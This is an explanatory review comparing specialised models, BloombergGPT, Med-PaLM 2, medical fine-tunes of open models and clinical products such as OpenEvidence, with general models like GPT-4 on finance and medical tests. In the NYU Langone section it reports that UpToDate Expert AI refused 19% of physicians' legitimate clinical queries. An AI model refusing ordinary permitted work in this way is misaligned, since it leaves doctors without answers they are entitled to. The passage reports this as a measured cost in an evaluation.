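Bloomberg sells financial data and news, mainly through the Terminal, software that traders and analysts use to look up prices, company filings and research. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that Bloomberg's researchers trained from scratch for this business and announced in March 2023. Within months GPT-4, a general model, had outscored it on four of the five public tests for which both had results.

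### Why Bloomberg mixed financial and general text

Small models trained only on scientific or medical text had recently beaten larger general models in their own fields, and Wu and colleagues concluded that "general models cannot replace them". But Bloomberg also had many kinds of language tasks, which a general model handles well. Galactica, a model trained on scientific text, had done surprisingly well on ordinary language tests, so the team hoped one model could be the best at finance without being poor at everything else. They combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion of general text, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia.

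The financial half, FinPile, covered documents from March 2007 to July 2022. About 82% of it came from web pages on sites that Bloomberg had judged financially relevant. Company filings made up 4%, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up only 1.4%.

The supply of financial text also limited the model's size. The team had a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours and used the "Chinchilla" scaling laws to estimate the best combination of model size and training text for that budget, which was about 50 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The team had only 709 billion tokens and didn't want to reduce the share of financial text below half by adding more general text. They trained a model with 50.6 billion parameters on 512 GPUs for about 53 days, and stopped after 569 billion tokens because its predictions on held-out text were no longer improving.

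A common rule gives the computing this took. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and four more when training works out how to adjust the parameters. For *N* parameters and *D* tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (50.6 \times 10^9) \times (569 \times 10^9) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}$$

Wu and colleagues report that training BloombergGPT took 2.36 × 10²³ operations. The usual estimate, six operations per parameter for each token of training text, gives about 1.7 × 10²³. Most of the difference comes from a technique that saves memory by computing each prediction twice, which raises the six operations to eight and the estimate to 2.3 × 10²³. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on an open alternative, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million.

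### What BloombergGPT beat

The team compared BloombergGPT with three open general models, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). On most tests, each prompt contained a few solved examples and no description of the task. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tests and averaged 62.5, against 54.4 for BLOOM, the best of the others. BLOOM's training used 2.24 times as much computing as BloombergGPT's, which suggests that training on financial text can make up for a moderate disadvantage in computing. However, only a third of BLOOM's training text was in English, which may explain part of the gap.

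The lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal tests. In one, the models had to judge whether a news story would raise, lower or not change investors' confidence in a company. BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the others between 14 and 21 on F1, which combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Guessing at random among three labels would score at least 33, so the other models probably did not understand the labels. Financial sentiment can differ from ordinary sentiment. A headline about 10,000 job cuts, for example, sounds bad but may please investors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that FinPile probably contained the test documents, though without their labels.

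BLOOM was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places, but BloombergGPT led when the task was to give each company's stock ticker, which takes some knowledge of the market. BloombergGPT also matched BLOOM on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with an average of 39.2, though the older GPT-3 had scored 43.9. The comparison didn't include ChatGPT or GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month.

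### GPT-4 on the same kinds of task

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) filled that gap a few months later in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* The team, from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight datasets. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because outsiders couldn't run the model. They also included the best models trained for each individual task, most of them far smaller than any of the language models.

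The table gives the OpenAI models' scores with the best prompting the team tried. The scores in the last two rows are accuracy, and the rest are F1.

| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 79 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 88 | 78 | 75 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about a stock | 72 | 70 | – | 72 |
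| Classifying headlines about gold | 86 | 75 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 52 | 61 | 83 |
| Identifying how two entities are related | 47 | 30 | – | 56 |
| Calculations from company reports | 78 | 64 | – | 69 |
| The same, as a conversation | 76 | 60 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task both were tested on except finding names. ChatGPT did worse than Li and colleagues' summary implies, because it lost to BloombergGPT on classifying headlines as well as finding names. The headline scores aren't strictly comparable, since Li and colleagues used a version of the dataset with six categories and Bloomberg used one with nine.

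The widest gap between GPT-4 and BloombergGPT on a reasoning task was in conversations about company reports, where GPT-4 scored 33 points higher. A typical question asks for the growth in profit between two years, and later questions build on earlier answers. GPT-4 took the test under harder conditions. Bloomberg had given its model the correct earlier answers, whereas Li and colleagues gave each model its own, so one mistake could make later answers wrong.

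The general models also did better on longer calculations. On single questions that needed more than two steps, ChatGPT got 32% right and the model trained for the task got 23%, although the trained model did better on short ones. This is only limited evidence against the view that general models know financial terms but can't reason with them, because Li and colleagues consider even these calculations basic by the standards of financial analysis. ChatGPT also made elementary errors, such as adding $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million to get $3,672 million, a billion too much. Human experts scored 91% on the single questions, well above GPT-4's 78%.

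Small models trained for the task still beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines, finding names and identifying relations. Neither the difficulty of these tasks nor the financial knowledge they require explains why. Li and colleagues rated both calculation and finding names as hard and requiring a lot of financial knowledge, yet GPT-4 beat the trained model at calculation and lost to it by 26 points at finding names.

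A better explanation is that some tasks depend on conventions that the prompt doesn't spell out. A growth rate has one correct value, but Wu and colleagues point out that the correct way to label names depends on the instructions given to the people who labelled the data. Those instructions determine whether to mark "Mr. Musk" or just "Musk" as the name, and whether "Twitter" is a company or a product. A small model can learn such conventions from labelled examples. The best system at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method that predates language models. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements from the same collection and 17 after training on general text labelled for another project. It had learned one set of labels for one kind of document, and very little about names in general. A firm with its own labelled decisions can gain the same advantage, as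 the hedge fund Bridgewater has since shown.

BloombergGPT scored 61 at finding names, four points more than GPT-4. Financial training doesn't explain this lead, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with less than half as many parameters, also scored 61. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's kind of post-training does little for this sort of labelling. The test also had only 98 samples, too few to conclude much from a four-point difference.

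### Computing power or financial text

The usual explanation for GPT-4's win is computing power. Ethan Mollick uses BloombergGPT to illustrate this in *Scaling*, a 2024 article in the newsletter One Useful Thing. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but *Compute-intensive models*, a table of estimates, puts its training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 120 times the estimate above for BloombergGPT, or 90 times Bloomberg's own total. The GPT-4 estimate is uncertain, but the research group Epoch AI gives a similar figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3 Opus, which it describes as close to GPT-4 in training compute.

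Computing power can't account for the whole gap. On the sentiment of financial news, BloombergGPT and its three rivals all scored between 45 and 51, although the largest had used nearly seven times as much computing as the smallest. ChatGPT scored 78 on the same task with no examples in its prompt. OpenAI had post-trained ChatGPT to follow instructions, while Bloomberg had trained its model only to predict the next token and then tested it without instructions. Much of the gap on this task probably comes from post-training and prompting, which Bloomberg could have improved without a bigger model.

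The other explanation is that financial text adds less than Bloomberg had hoped. Most of FinPile came from the web, where general developers also collect their data, and only a tiny share was material that Bloomberg alone had. The model stopped improving before it had read the whole corpus once, though Wu and colleagues think that much longer training might still have helped. But BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, which was trained with more computing power and less financial text. BloombergGPT's advantage was greatest on Bloomberg's internal tests. Li and colleagues could only use public tests, and GPT-4 might have done worse on the internal ones.

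Wu and colleagues didn't report training a second model of the same size, with the same computing, on general text alone. That comparison would settle how much the financial text helped. On the existing evidence, it helped BloombergGPT against models of roughly the same scale, but not enough to match models with a hundred times more computing and better post-training.

More money alone wouldn't have solved this. Under the scaling formulas Bloomberg used, a model with a training budget the size of GPT-4's should have about 400 billion parameters and be trained on 8.7 trillion tokens. If half of those tokens were financial, the developer would need about 4.4 trillion tokens of financial text, twelve times as much as FinPile, which was already among the largest collections for a single field. A specialised developer could make up the shortfall by repeating its documents or adding general text,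 but with enough general text the result would be a general model trained on some extra financial text.

### What Bloomberg and open developers did next

Developers of open financial models mostly gave up training from scratch. *FinGPT* criticised BloombergGPT for its closed data, its cost and how quickly a model of financial markets goes out of date. FinGPT's developers fine-tuned existing open models instead. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes five later models from the company Dragon LLM. These were built from versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that could already follow instructions, so the researchers didn't have to teach that again.

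Caillaut and colleagues used a training set of about two million samples, 54% of them on finance. Most of the rest was translation and general text, partly to keep the models from forgetting what they had already learned. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 10,000 GPU-hours to train, against roughly 650,000 for BloombergGPT, but its GPUs were newer and faster, so the saving in computing was somewhat smaller than the difference in hours. Caillaut and colleagues report consistent gains over the original models on financial tasks, in their own company's tests. They also concede that specialised models often become obsolete soon after the next general models appear, and that adaptation may get harder as general models improve. Thomson Reuters has similarly taken a strong open model and trained it further for law and tax.

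GPT-4's scores, from July 2023, are also out of date. General models have improved a lot since then, so its 13-point deficit against human experts doesn't show how today's models would perform. The failures on labelling conventions may last longer, because even a more capable model can't apply a convention it hasn't been given.

BloombergGPT is a research model that is "not used at all in any of our products", according to Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's Terminal products, in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap* (2026). The Terminal's new chat interface, ASKB, uses commercial models, open-weight models and small models that Bloomberg builds itself. Barlow says Bloomberg picks whichever model does best at a given step, or a smaller one where speed matters. By April 2026 about a third of the Terminal's 375,000 users had access to a trial version, according to a WIRED report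 quoted in Slashdot's *The Bloomberg Terminal Is Getting an AI Makeover*. The full release, announced in Bloomberg's *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026), followed in October.

ASKB retrieves financial information from Bloomberg's databases when a user asks a question, which avoids the problem of ageing training data. BloombergGPT could name Citigroup's chief executive correctly in 2023, but its training data stopped in July 2022, so it would have missed any later change. ASKB also shows the database query behind an answer. Wu and colleagues had shown that BloombergGPT could translate plain English into such queries. Software can also check whether a figure in an ASKB summary appears in the cited source. Bloomberg now sells access to the data for other companies' AI systems too, and in September 2026 it launched a service that connects the data to applications its clients run themselves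 (Bloomberg, 2026).

Bloomberg doesn't publish accuracy results for ASKB, so we don't know whether it answers financial questions better than a general model with the same data. Bloomberg polled more than 100 senior decision-makers at UK financial firms, and half named invented facts and numerical errors as their main obstacle to adopting AI.

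## Medical models compared with the general models they were built from

Bloomberg never reported how well a general model of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing, would have performed. Medicine has many comparisons close to this, because most developers of medical models start from a published general model that anyone can test against the medical one. The best-known comparison, however, was between models from rival companies.

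### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was made by fine-tuning PaLM 2, Google's general model at the time. The training data included 193,000 exam questions and only 64 consumer questions with long answers, but the consumer questions were weighted to make up a quarter of the mix. In the exam tests, the model first wrote 11 answers to each question. It then used all 11 to write 33 improved answers, and the most common of these became its final answer. This method scored 85.4% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A version tuned only for exam questions reached 86.5%, a record at the time.

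Researchers at Microsoft responded that November. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, left GPT-4's parameters alone and changed only its prompts. Their method, Medprompt, works like this:

1. GPT-4 answers every question in the test's training set and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps the questions it got right and discards the rest.
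2. A second model turns each kept question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings.
3. When a new question arrives, the software finds the five stored questions whose vectors are closest to it.
4. GPT-4 receives those five questions with its own earlier reasoning and answers, followed by the new question.
5. It answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

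One question in the paper asks which muscle would help to treat a marathon runner's rib pain. If three of the five runs chose pectoralis minor and two chose latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor would be the final answer, whichever letter it had in each run. Shuffling the answer options helps because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions, regardless of their content.

The table shows six of the nine tests in the comparison, with scores in per cent.

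| Test | Med-PaLM 2, best result | GPT-4, five solved examples | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| MMLU, college medicine | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 |

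GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher on eight of the nine tests and tied on the other, although its lead on PubMedQA was only one question out of 500. It also used 5 model calls per question instead of 44. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each test while they developed the method, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest (91.3% against 90.6%). They couldn't rule out that some of the test questions were in GPT-4's original training data.

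Both models' scores depended heavily on prompting. With only five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored higher on five of the nine tests and Med-PaLM 2 on four. Medprompt's largest single gain on MedQA, 3.4 points, came from the written reasoning. GPT-4 scored higher with examples of its own reasoning (86.9%) than with examples that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

Nori and colleagues say that their method, Medprompt, makes no specific use of medical expertise. That is true of the procedure, which raised scores by about as much on exams in other fields, including law and accounting. But Medprompt needs a set of solved exam questions to use as examples. For MedQA, the examples in GPT-4's prompts came from the training set that Google had used to tune Med-PaLM 2.

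The comparison of GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2 showed that a company could get the best exam scores without retraining a model. It couldn't show whether medical tuning had helped Med-PaLM 2, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were different models and Singhal and colleagues gave no scores for PaLM 2 without the tuning.

### Testing a model against its own base

Most open medical models of that period came from continued pretraining. *MedLLM* (2026) outlines their history. PMC-LLaMA's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4.8 million biomedical papers. Meditron's developers did the same with 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, using 48.1 billion tokens of articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines from PubMed and similar sources.

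Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this extra training helped by comparing seven medical language models, each with the general model it was built from, on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model and test, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples and kept the one that did best on separate practice questions. Where a medical model came with a recommended format, they used that and varied only the examples.

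They then measured the difference in accuracy on the *n* test questions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m_j - g_j)$$

Here *m* is 1 if the medical model answered question *j* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *g* is the same for the general model. To estimate how much of the difference could be chance, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated Δ for each. The medical model won if the middle 95% of those values were all above zero, lost if they were all below zero, and tied otherwise.

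With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B had more wins than losses, both with and without examples, and its base model was weak. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost on 12 of the 13 tests.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned most of the material used to train the medical models. Nearly all the medical models were trained mainly on PubMed, which is often part of general training data too.

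Many of the losses probably came from the format of the answers. When the software forced every model to pick one of the answer letters, the share of losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share of wins hardly changed. Nine of the 13 tests had only 100 to 310 questions, so a real gain of one or two points on those tests would usually have counted as a tie. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large gains from this kind of training, but not against small ones.

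### How a shared prompt can create a false gain

Many earlier evaluations had given both models the same prompt, which sounds fair but often isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models take a test of 265 questions with two prompt formats:

| Format | Medical model | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 66% |
| B | 69% | 73% |

A developer who has tuned the prompt for the medical model will use format A for both models and report a gain of 6 points. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error is a little over 5 points, so the gain is statistically significant. But the gain comes entirely from the prompt, because the base model scores 73% when it uses its own best format, which ties with the medical model's 72%.

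The result was similar for Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama-2. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, compared the two models on 11 tests. Clinical-Camel won on 6 and lost on none when both models used the prompts chosen for it, but won on none and lost on 4 when each model used its own. On one test, the best format for Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between double asterisks, followed by an equals sign, while the best format for Llama-2 put three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The instructions and the questions were identical.

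Across all seven models, with no solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons under the fair procedure. The figure rose to 70.5% when the team tuned the prompts for the medical models alone and counted any lead, however small, as a win. A developer could make both mistakes in good faith and publish an impressive result.

### Whether exam questions are the right test

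Defenders of medical training can reply that it improves skills exams don't measure. A model that has read thousands of case reports might be no better at multiple choice but much better at reading a patient's record. Jeong and colleagues accepted this possibility, and their extended study added tests based on real clinical notes. For example, the models had to tell from a discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes, or work out what an abbreviation stood for. The study also covered ten medical language models, up from seven, and checked whether medical models were better starting points for further fine-tuning.

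| Test | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, no solved examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three solved examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning both models on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The medical models showed no clear overall advantage on clinical notes. Two of them won on most of the note tests when the prompt contained no examples, but their base, Llama-2-70B, had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the gain may just be that they had learned to answer in the expected way. The medical models had a consistent advantage only on exam questions after further fine-tuning, where they never lost to their base models but gained only 1.6 points on average. Those based on Llama 3 also tended to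 win less often there than those based on the older Llama 2, which suggests that continued pretraining adds less as the base models improve.

Two studies tested medical models on open-ended work rather than questions with fixed answers. In the study by Singhal and colleagues, physicians compared long answers to consumers' questions and preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. The model's answers were typically more than twice as long, which may have helped, and the study didn't include PaLM 2 without medical tuning. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) compared a tuned model with its base, and an LLM judge preferred the tuned model's predictions in 84% of 50 cases. That is a large margin, but the sample is small and the tuned model's reasoning was generally more detailed, which can sway a judge.

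*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) also argues against relying on multiple-choice tests. It reports that a clinical model's knowledge and writing ability develop separately during continued pretraining, so an exam score is a poor guide to the quality of a written summary. Good exam results don't reliably carry over to clinical decisions either. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test from hospital data and found that even advanced general models did much worse on it than on standard exams.

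### Later medical models

Jeong and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024, before developers began to train medical models to reason. Newer comparisons only partly support their finding. Medical training now helps small models fairly often, but its effect on larger ones is less consistent.

Google built MedGemma, the most widely tested of the newer models, from its open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma learned to imitate a larger model's answers to questions from medical exams and consumers, along with about 200,000 synthetic questions, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. The developers added no medical text to the pretraining data because Gemma's original data was already so large and general. This reasoning fits Jeong and colleagues' explanation for the poor results of earlier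 models. MedGemma therefore tests the effect of medical post-training, but not of additional pretraining on medical text.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a large set of medical tests. The scores below are win rates on the 19 tests whose answers software can check. A win rate is a weighted average of how often a model beat the others.

| Medical model | Win rate | General model | Win rate |
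|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan-M2 (32B) | 0.552 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 (235B) | 0.598 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.603 |

MedGemma's gains are more convincing than most because they held on the majority of the tests, not only those whose training questions Google had used. But Warner and colleagues didn't tune prompts for each model, so some of the difference could come from the prompts, an effect Jeong and colleagues had shown. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base isn't, so medical training may not explain its lead over the base. Qwen3-30B, a newer general reasoning model, narrowly beat Baichuan-M2.

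Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on these exams but higher on open-ended tests, by 0.568 to 0.516. This is some of the best evidence that exams don't measure what medical training improves. However, language models graded the open-ended answers, so a style that such graders score highly could account for part of the lead.

Several other teams have compared MedGemma with Gemma on more specific tasks. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that on difficult real cases presented over several turns, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma diagnosed better than Gemma in most specialties. The 27-billion-parameter version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested how well models find medical terms in Japanese records. The difference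 between the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and Gemma was small and changed direction between training runs. A 13-billion-parameter Japanese medical model beat its general counterpart in all three runs, but only modestly. On medical images, *MMBU* (2026) found gains for MedGemma in several areas and losses for another medical model, Lingshu-32B, in most.

*MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. LLM judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's when the models wrote without source documents. When both models received the documents, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. The medical training seems mainly to have improved recall, and retrieval can supply the same facts. This matters for commercial products such as OpenEvidence, which search the medical literature before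 they answer.

Some training seems to improve more than recall of the material it covers. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on psychiatry and tested them on questions from other parts of medicine. The trained models beat their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences. *Tug of Watts* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The larger ones gained most, and the 14-billion-parameter model's average on exam-style tests rose from 74.7% to 81.0%.

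A second round of medical training may add little. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes improvements on several text tests to better post-training, but Warner and colleagues measured almost the same win rate for the new 4-billion-parameter version (0.376) as for the old one (0.378).

### Choosing between medical tuning and a better general model

A hospital that can use any model has little reason to choose one of these medical models. The top five models on Warner and colleagues' checkable tests were all general ones, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which have since released stronger models. Baichuan-M3 came eighth on those tests and third on the open-ended ones, behind two versions of GPT-5.

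However, many hospitals can't send patient records to an outside company. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), a German study, argues that data protection rules lead hospitals to run small models on their own computers, and that such models struggle with medical terminology, especially in languages other than English. The case for medical training is strongest here, because small models have the most room to improve and general training data covers these languages less well.

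Even then, choosing a better general model may help more than medical tuning. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of breast cancer patients, using local hardware with 160 GB of GPU memory. Llama-3.1-70B, a general model, was significantly more accurate than the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and MedGemma. Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, did about as well as the best 70-billion-parameter models, so a hospital without enough memory for a larger model could also gain by switching to a different general model of similar size.

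## OpenEvidence and UpToDate against general chatbots

Many doctors use another kind of specialised system, a commercial product that searches the medical literature and writes an answer from what it finds. The best known is OpenEvidence. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) cites company figures that put its use at an estimated 40% of physicians. In June and July 2026, three studies compared such products with general models. The general models did better in the first study, and the clinical products did better in the other two.

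### How the clinical products work

These products rely on retrieval-augmented generation. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, describes how one of them, Doximity Ask, works. The software identifies the clinical question and searches an index of millions of journal articles and specialty guidelines. The company updates this index daily. For a complicated patient, the software breaks the problem into steps and can use medical calculators and structured drug information.

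OpenEvidence drew on 35 million publications as of February 2025, according to Contrary Research. It has content agreements with journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its answers cite the underlying papers. Wolters Kluwer, which owns the older clinical reference work UpToDate, makes UpToDate Expert AI. AMBOSS, with its search assistant LiSA, and Glass Health offer similar tools.

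Suppose a doctor asks how soon after delivery to recheck HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, in a patient with prediabetes, much as one OpenEvidence user did. Both a clinical product and a general chatbot with web search can look for a guideline and cite it, so the difference may lie in the library, the search engine and the instructions to the model. The companies don't disclose their architectures or base models, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, so each of the three studies could only test whole products.

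### The NYU Langone study

Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, published the first study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. They compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each system answered 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI built with physicians' criteria.

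The third test used 100 queries that NYU physicians had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and three of the twelve saw each answer. They gave between 1 and 4 points for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team added Google's AI search summaries to this test because doctors come across them all the time. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German news site heise, gives the results:

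| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Physicians' rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models came first on all three tests, but by very different margins. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gap on HealthBench was much wider. On the physicians' own queries, the general models led the clinical products by 0.28 to 0.45 points, and they did better on most individual questions as well as on average. Google's free search summaries did about as well as the two clinical products.

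UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the physicians' queries, whereas the general models refused between 1% and 3%. These refusals may have lowered UpToDate's average score, depending on how the raters scored them. If every refusal got the minimum of 1 point, the answers that UpToDate did give would average about 3.7, as good as Gemini's. In that case, UpToDate's problem would be frequent refusals rather than poor advice, though a doctor who needs an answer might still prefer Gemini. The differences in safety ratings between the systems were not statistically significant, but in written comments the raters often mentioned safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and Google.

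### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its first objection was contamination. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, says in Palmer (2026), *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that the general models were trained on the test questions and answers, which OpenEvidence had chosen to keep out of its own training data. This is plausible, because MedQA has been public for years. But OpenEvidence had itself used exam scores as advertising. Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that in 2025 the company announced the first perfect score by an AI on the US medical licensing exam, and asks whether it would have called the exam unrepresentative if its product had done badly.

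The second objection was that HealthBench rewards style. OpenEvidence said one of its answers lost 20% for omitting a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, added that language models do the scoring and "tend to reward family resemblance". A panel of three AI models assessed the benchmark answers in the NYU study, whose peer reviewers had raised a similar concern about circularity.

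Later evidence supports Bonis. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight general models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did, by an average of 1.22 places. Because this compares rankings of the same answers, better writing can't explain the difference. The bias remained when the scoring criteria were removed. A clinical product that never serves as a judge doesn't benefit from this bias, so the HealthBench gap probably overstates the general models' lead.

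Neither objection applies to the 100 physician queries, because they weren't public and people rated the answers. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical research centre, considered this the most compelling part of the study. However, Ghassemi pointed out that general models are more fluent and conversational, which would help them in a holistic rating. The team added this test only after the peer reviewers' criticism. OpenEvidence complained about that and about the lack of detail on how the team selected the queries. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers had released their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set. The timing seems unimportant, because peer review is supposed to improve studies, but the selection could have affected the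 result.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. The researchers do recommend that hospitals develop models using their own data, which NYU has an interest in doing. That interest is a reason to want the full set of queries, but it doesn't show that the ratings were wrong.

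### Real-POCQi: queries from OpenEvidence's own users

Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the NYU paper came out. The group posted its results less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. They named their benchmark Real-POCQi, for real-world point-of-care queries.

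The 620 questions came from physicians who had used OpenEvidence in one week of June. A language model lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. One asked what size distinguishes a nodule in the lung from a mass, and another whether semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, has a link to a particular eye disease. A practising physician in the relevant specialty then saw two answers side by side, with the systems' names hidden, and compared them on five criteria. For each criterion the physician could call one answer much better or somewhat better, or call the two about equal. With *W* wins, *L* losses and *N* comparisons, a system's win difference is:

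$$\text{win difference} = \frac{W - L}{N}$$

For example, physicians considered OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, which leaves about 40% ties and a win difference of roughly 30 points. These are points of preference, so they don't mean that OpenEvidence answered 30% more questions correctly. The table shows each system's win difference against the other three when physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations:

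| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on all five ratings, but many of its wins were slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only the "much better" verdicts, its lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points. The physicians spent a median of 127 seconds reading two answers and making five judgements, which left little time to check facts. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, although the physicians couldn't see the citations. They may have judged the guidelines and trials mentioned in the text, or their general impression of an answer may have influenced all five ratings.

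Answer length helps explain why GPT-5.5 came last, but not why OpenEvidence came first. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and it no longer trailed on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. But OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 17 points even when its answer was shorter, whereas Claude and Gemini lost by more than 20 points when theirs were.
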